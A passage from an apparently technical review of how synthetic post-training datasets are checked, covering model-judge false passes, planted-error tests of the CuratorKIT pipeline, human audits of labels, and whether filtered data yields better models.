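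One of the good answers printed in the paper looks like a false pass. A hospital pharmacist asks about an antibiotic dose, and one rule requires the reply to ask about local resistance patterns and institutional guidelines. The reply asks only about resistance. The validator noted that the guidelines were missing but accepted the answer on the grounds that the rule didn't require both. Under a strict reading, the answer only partly meets the rule, and judges often passed this kind of violation in the tests described earlier.

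Some of the rules in this dataset concern format, length or required keywords, so code could check them. Running that code over all 28,683 accepted items would count GPT-4.1's false passes on those rules and take almost no compute. Any pipeline with a model validator can do the same for its own computable rules. The count wouldn't apply to rules about meaning, but a high one would be a good reason to audit those too.

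Li and colleagues also came close to comparing natural violations with planted ones. For one set of pairs, they took 32 ordinary answers to each question and paired the answer that scored best on the rules with the worst. For the other, they had a model rewrite one passage of a good answer so that it broke a rule. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Base, a model without instruction training, chose the better answer in 81% of the edited pairs but only 21% to 29% of the natural ones.

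The model scored 21% on the natural pairs, where guessing would have scored about 50%. The researchers conclude that these pairs were too hard, but difficulty alone can't explain a score below chance. The model may have favoured some feature of the worse answers, such as their length, or some of the scores used to form the pairs may have been wrong. The experiment shows that a model can do well on edited examples and badly on natural ones, but not how much harder natural violations are to detect.

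### Judges tested on planted errors

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested CuratorKIT on 1,500 passages from commercial contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia. Small Qwen3 models wrote three questions and answers about each passage, and the researchers planted errors in 20% of the records. One model judge scored how well each answer matched its source, and another scored its general quality. A record had to reach a minimum score from both judges.

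The judges rejected far more records than the researchers had altered. With the smallest generator, which has 1.7 billion parameters, at least one judge rejected 58% of the records. At least 38 of those 58 percentage points came from unaltered records. Some of these rejections were surely right, because a model that small makes plenty of mistakes of its own. Without human labels for the unaltered records, nobody can tell how many were false rejections.

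The two judges often rejected different records. In the same run, 18.4% of records failed both judges, 32.3% failed only on quality and 7.3% failed only on the match with the source. A pipeline that used only the quality judge would have accepted that 7.3%. This supports giving each kind of rule its own verdict, though it doesn't show that the extra rejections were correct.

The planted errors give a better idea of what got through. When a record failed, CuratorKIT tried to diagnose the cause and chose a matching repair, such as a stricter instruction to use only the source. The pipeline caught 67.0% of the planted errors with this method and 53.5% when it simply generated the record again, using the same judge and thresholds. A likely reason is that a plain retry can repeat the error and give the judge another chance to miss it. With targeted repair, the pipeline did worst on answers that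 contradicted their source, catching only 59.8% of them, although the judge had the source in its prompt.

A companion study, *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), compared three judges with 14, 27 and 35 billion parameters. Given the exact passage behind each answer, they detected unfaithful answers with F1 scores of 0.494, 0.594 and 0.614. Given a passage retrieved by search instead, they scored 0.514, 0.573 and 0.590. The exact passage helped the two larger judges slightly and didn't help the smallest. Earlier tests found that a judge needs the relevant evidence, but a judge that has it may still use it poorly. These models are small, and a leading model would probably score higher.

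One of CuratorKIT's programmatic checks is meant to reject records that contain credentials, such as access keys, but in a test it rejected clean records too. The researchers ran it on 184 records, which included a batch with credentials, one with personal details, one with hostile language and a clean control batch, and it rejected all of them. The researchers take this as confirmation that the check requiring the least computation stops contaminated data before the more demanding checks run.

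But the check also rejected the control batch, so it did not distinguish clean records from contaminated ones. Its false-pass rate in this test was 0, its false-rejection rate was 100% and its *J* was 0. The cause is probably a rule that flags random-looking strings, since an example in the paper raises the default limits for ordinary prose.

### What people found in the accepted records

Two of these pipelines reported human checks of their finished data. For *REDACT*, two people examined 510 labels, ten of each type. They agreed with 99.1% of the labels' positions and 99.1% of their types. Agreement on sensitivity, which the dataset grades as high, medium or low, was lower at 90.5%. Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. The sensitivity rule concerns meaning, and disagreement remained despite written instructions for borderline cases.

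With an error rate of 0.9% per label and an average of 24 labels per record, about one record in five would contain at least one position error if the errors were independent. Real errors probably cluster in difficult records, which would lower that share. The 0.9% also comes from a sample with ten labels of each type, which isn't a random sample of the dataset. Anyone who needs whole records to be correct would need the error rate per record.

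The same researchers also looked for missing labels, which checking existing labels cannot reveal. In 25 records with 521 items, they put the share of missed items below 3.3%, or at most about 17 missing labels.

They also had three language models score the records from 1 to 10. The labels' positions averaged 6.9 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8.4 from GPT-5.2 and 9.2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini returned valid scores for only 348 of the 500 records. A program had computed the positions, and people had found nearly all of them correct. A dataset builder who had only Claude's score might have spent time fixing positions that were already right. All three models gave their lowest scores to the sensitivity grades, which matches what people found, so the scores were more useful for comparing parts of the dataset than as absolute measures.

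The human check by Li and colleagues was less independent. The researchers themselves reviewed 100 items that had passed the pipeline's checks and agreed with the pipeline on 92% of them, with three people voting on uncertain cases. They had to confirm that the good answer obeyed every rule and that the flawed one broke the intended rules. They therefore knew the pipeline's verdict, which tends to raise agreement, so the true share of bad items could be higher than the audit suggests.

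### Whether cleaner data trained better models

A model's accuracy may reveal little about whether its training data was checked. The oncology researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on the records from each run and tested the copies on 737 real lung-cancer notes. No copy did better than always guessing the most common code for the tumour, the lymph nodes or distant spread. On 3,161 notes about many kinds of cancer, every copy, including the one trained on unchecked records, identified the tumour code correctly 59% to 62% of the time, compared with 35% for guessing.

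The bad records may still have been harmful. The researchers trained only one copy of the model on each dataset, so random variation could have hidden a modest benefit from removing them. The gate had also removed a third of the records, so cleaner data had to make up for that loss. The larger problem was probably that the synthetic notes didn't resemble real ones. They came from a single prompt template and contained every code equally often, while most of the real notes had the code for no distant spread. Checks on individual records can't detect faults like these, which are in the dataset as a whole.

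Bhattacharjee and colleagues found small gains from filtering. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on filtered or unfiltered records and compared its answers with reference answers, using a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. Filtering raised the score from 0.523 to 0.539 when the smallest generator had written the records, and from 0.573 to 0.576 when the largest had. The model scored higher with unfiltered records from the largest generator than with filtered records from the smallest. For builders who can afford it, a better generator may improve the trained model more than stricter filtering would.

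Average scores like these are a poor way to detect rare but serious errors. If 1% of the shop's replies promised a refund, an assistant trained on them might score as well as before on general helpfulness and still promise refunds to some customers. To detect this, the shop would have to test the assistant on requests likely to prompt such a promise, or search the training records for the word "refund".
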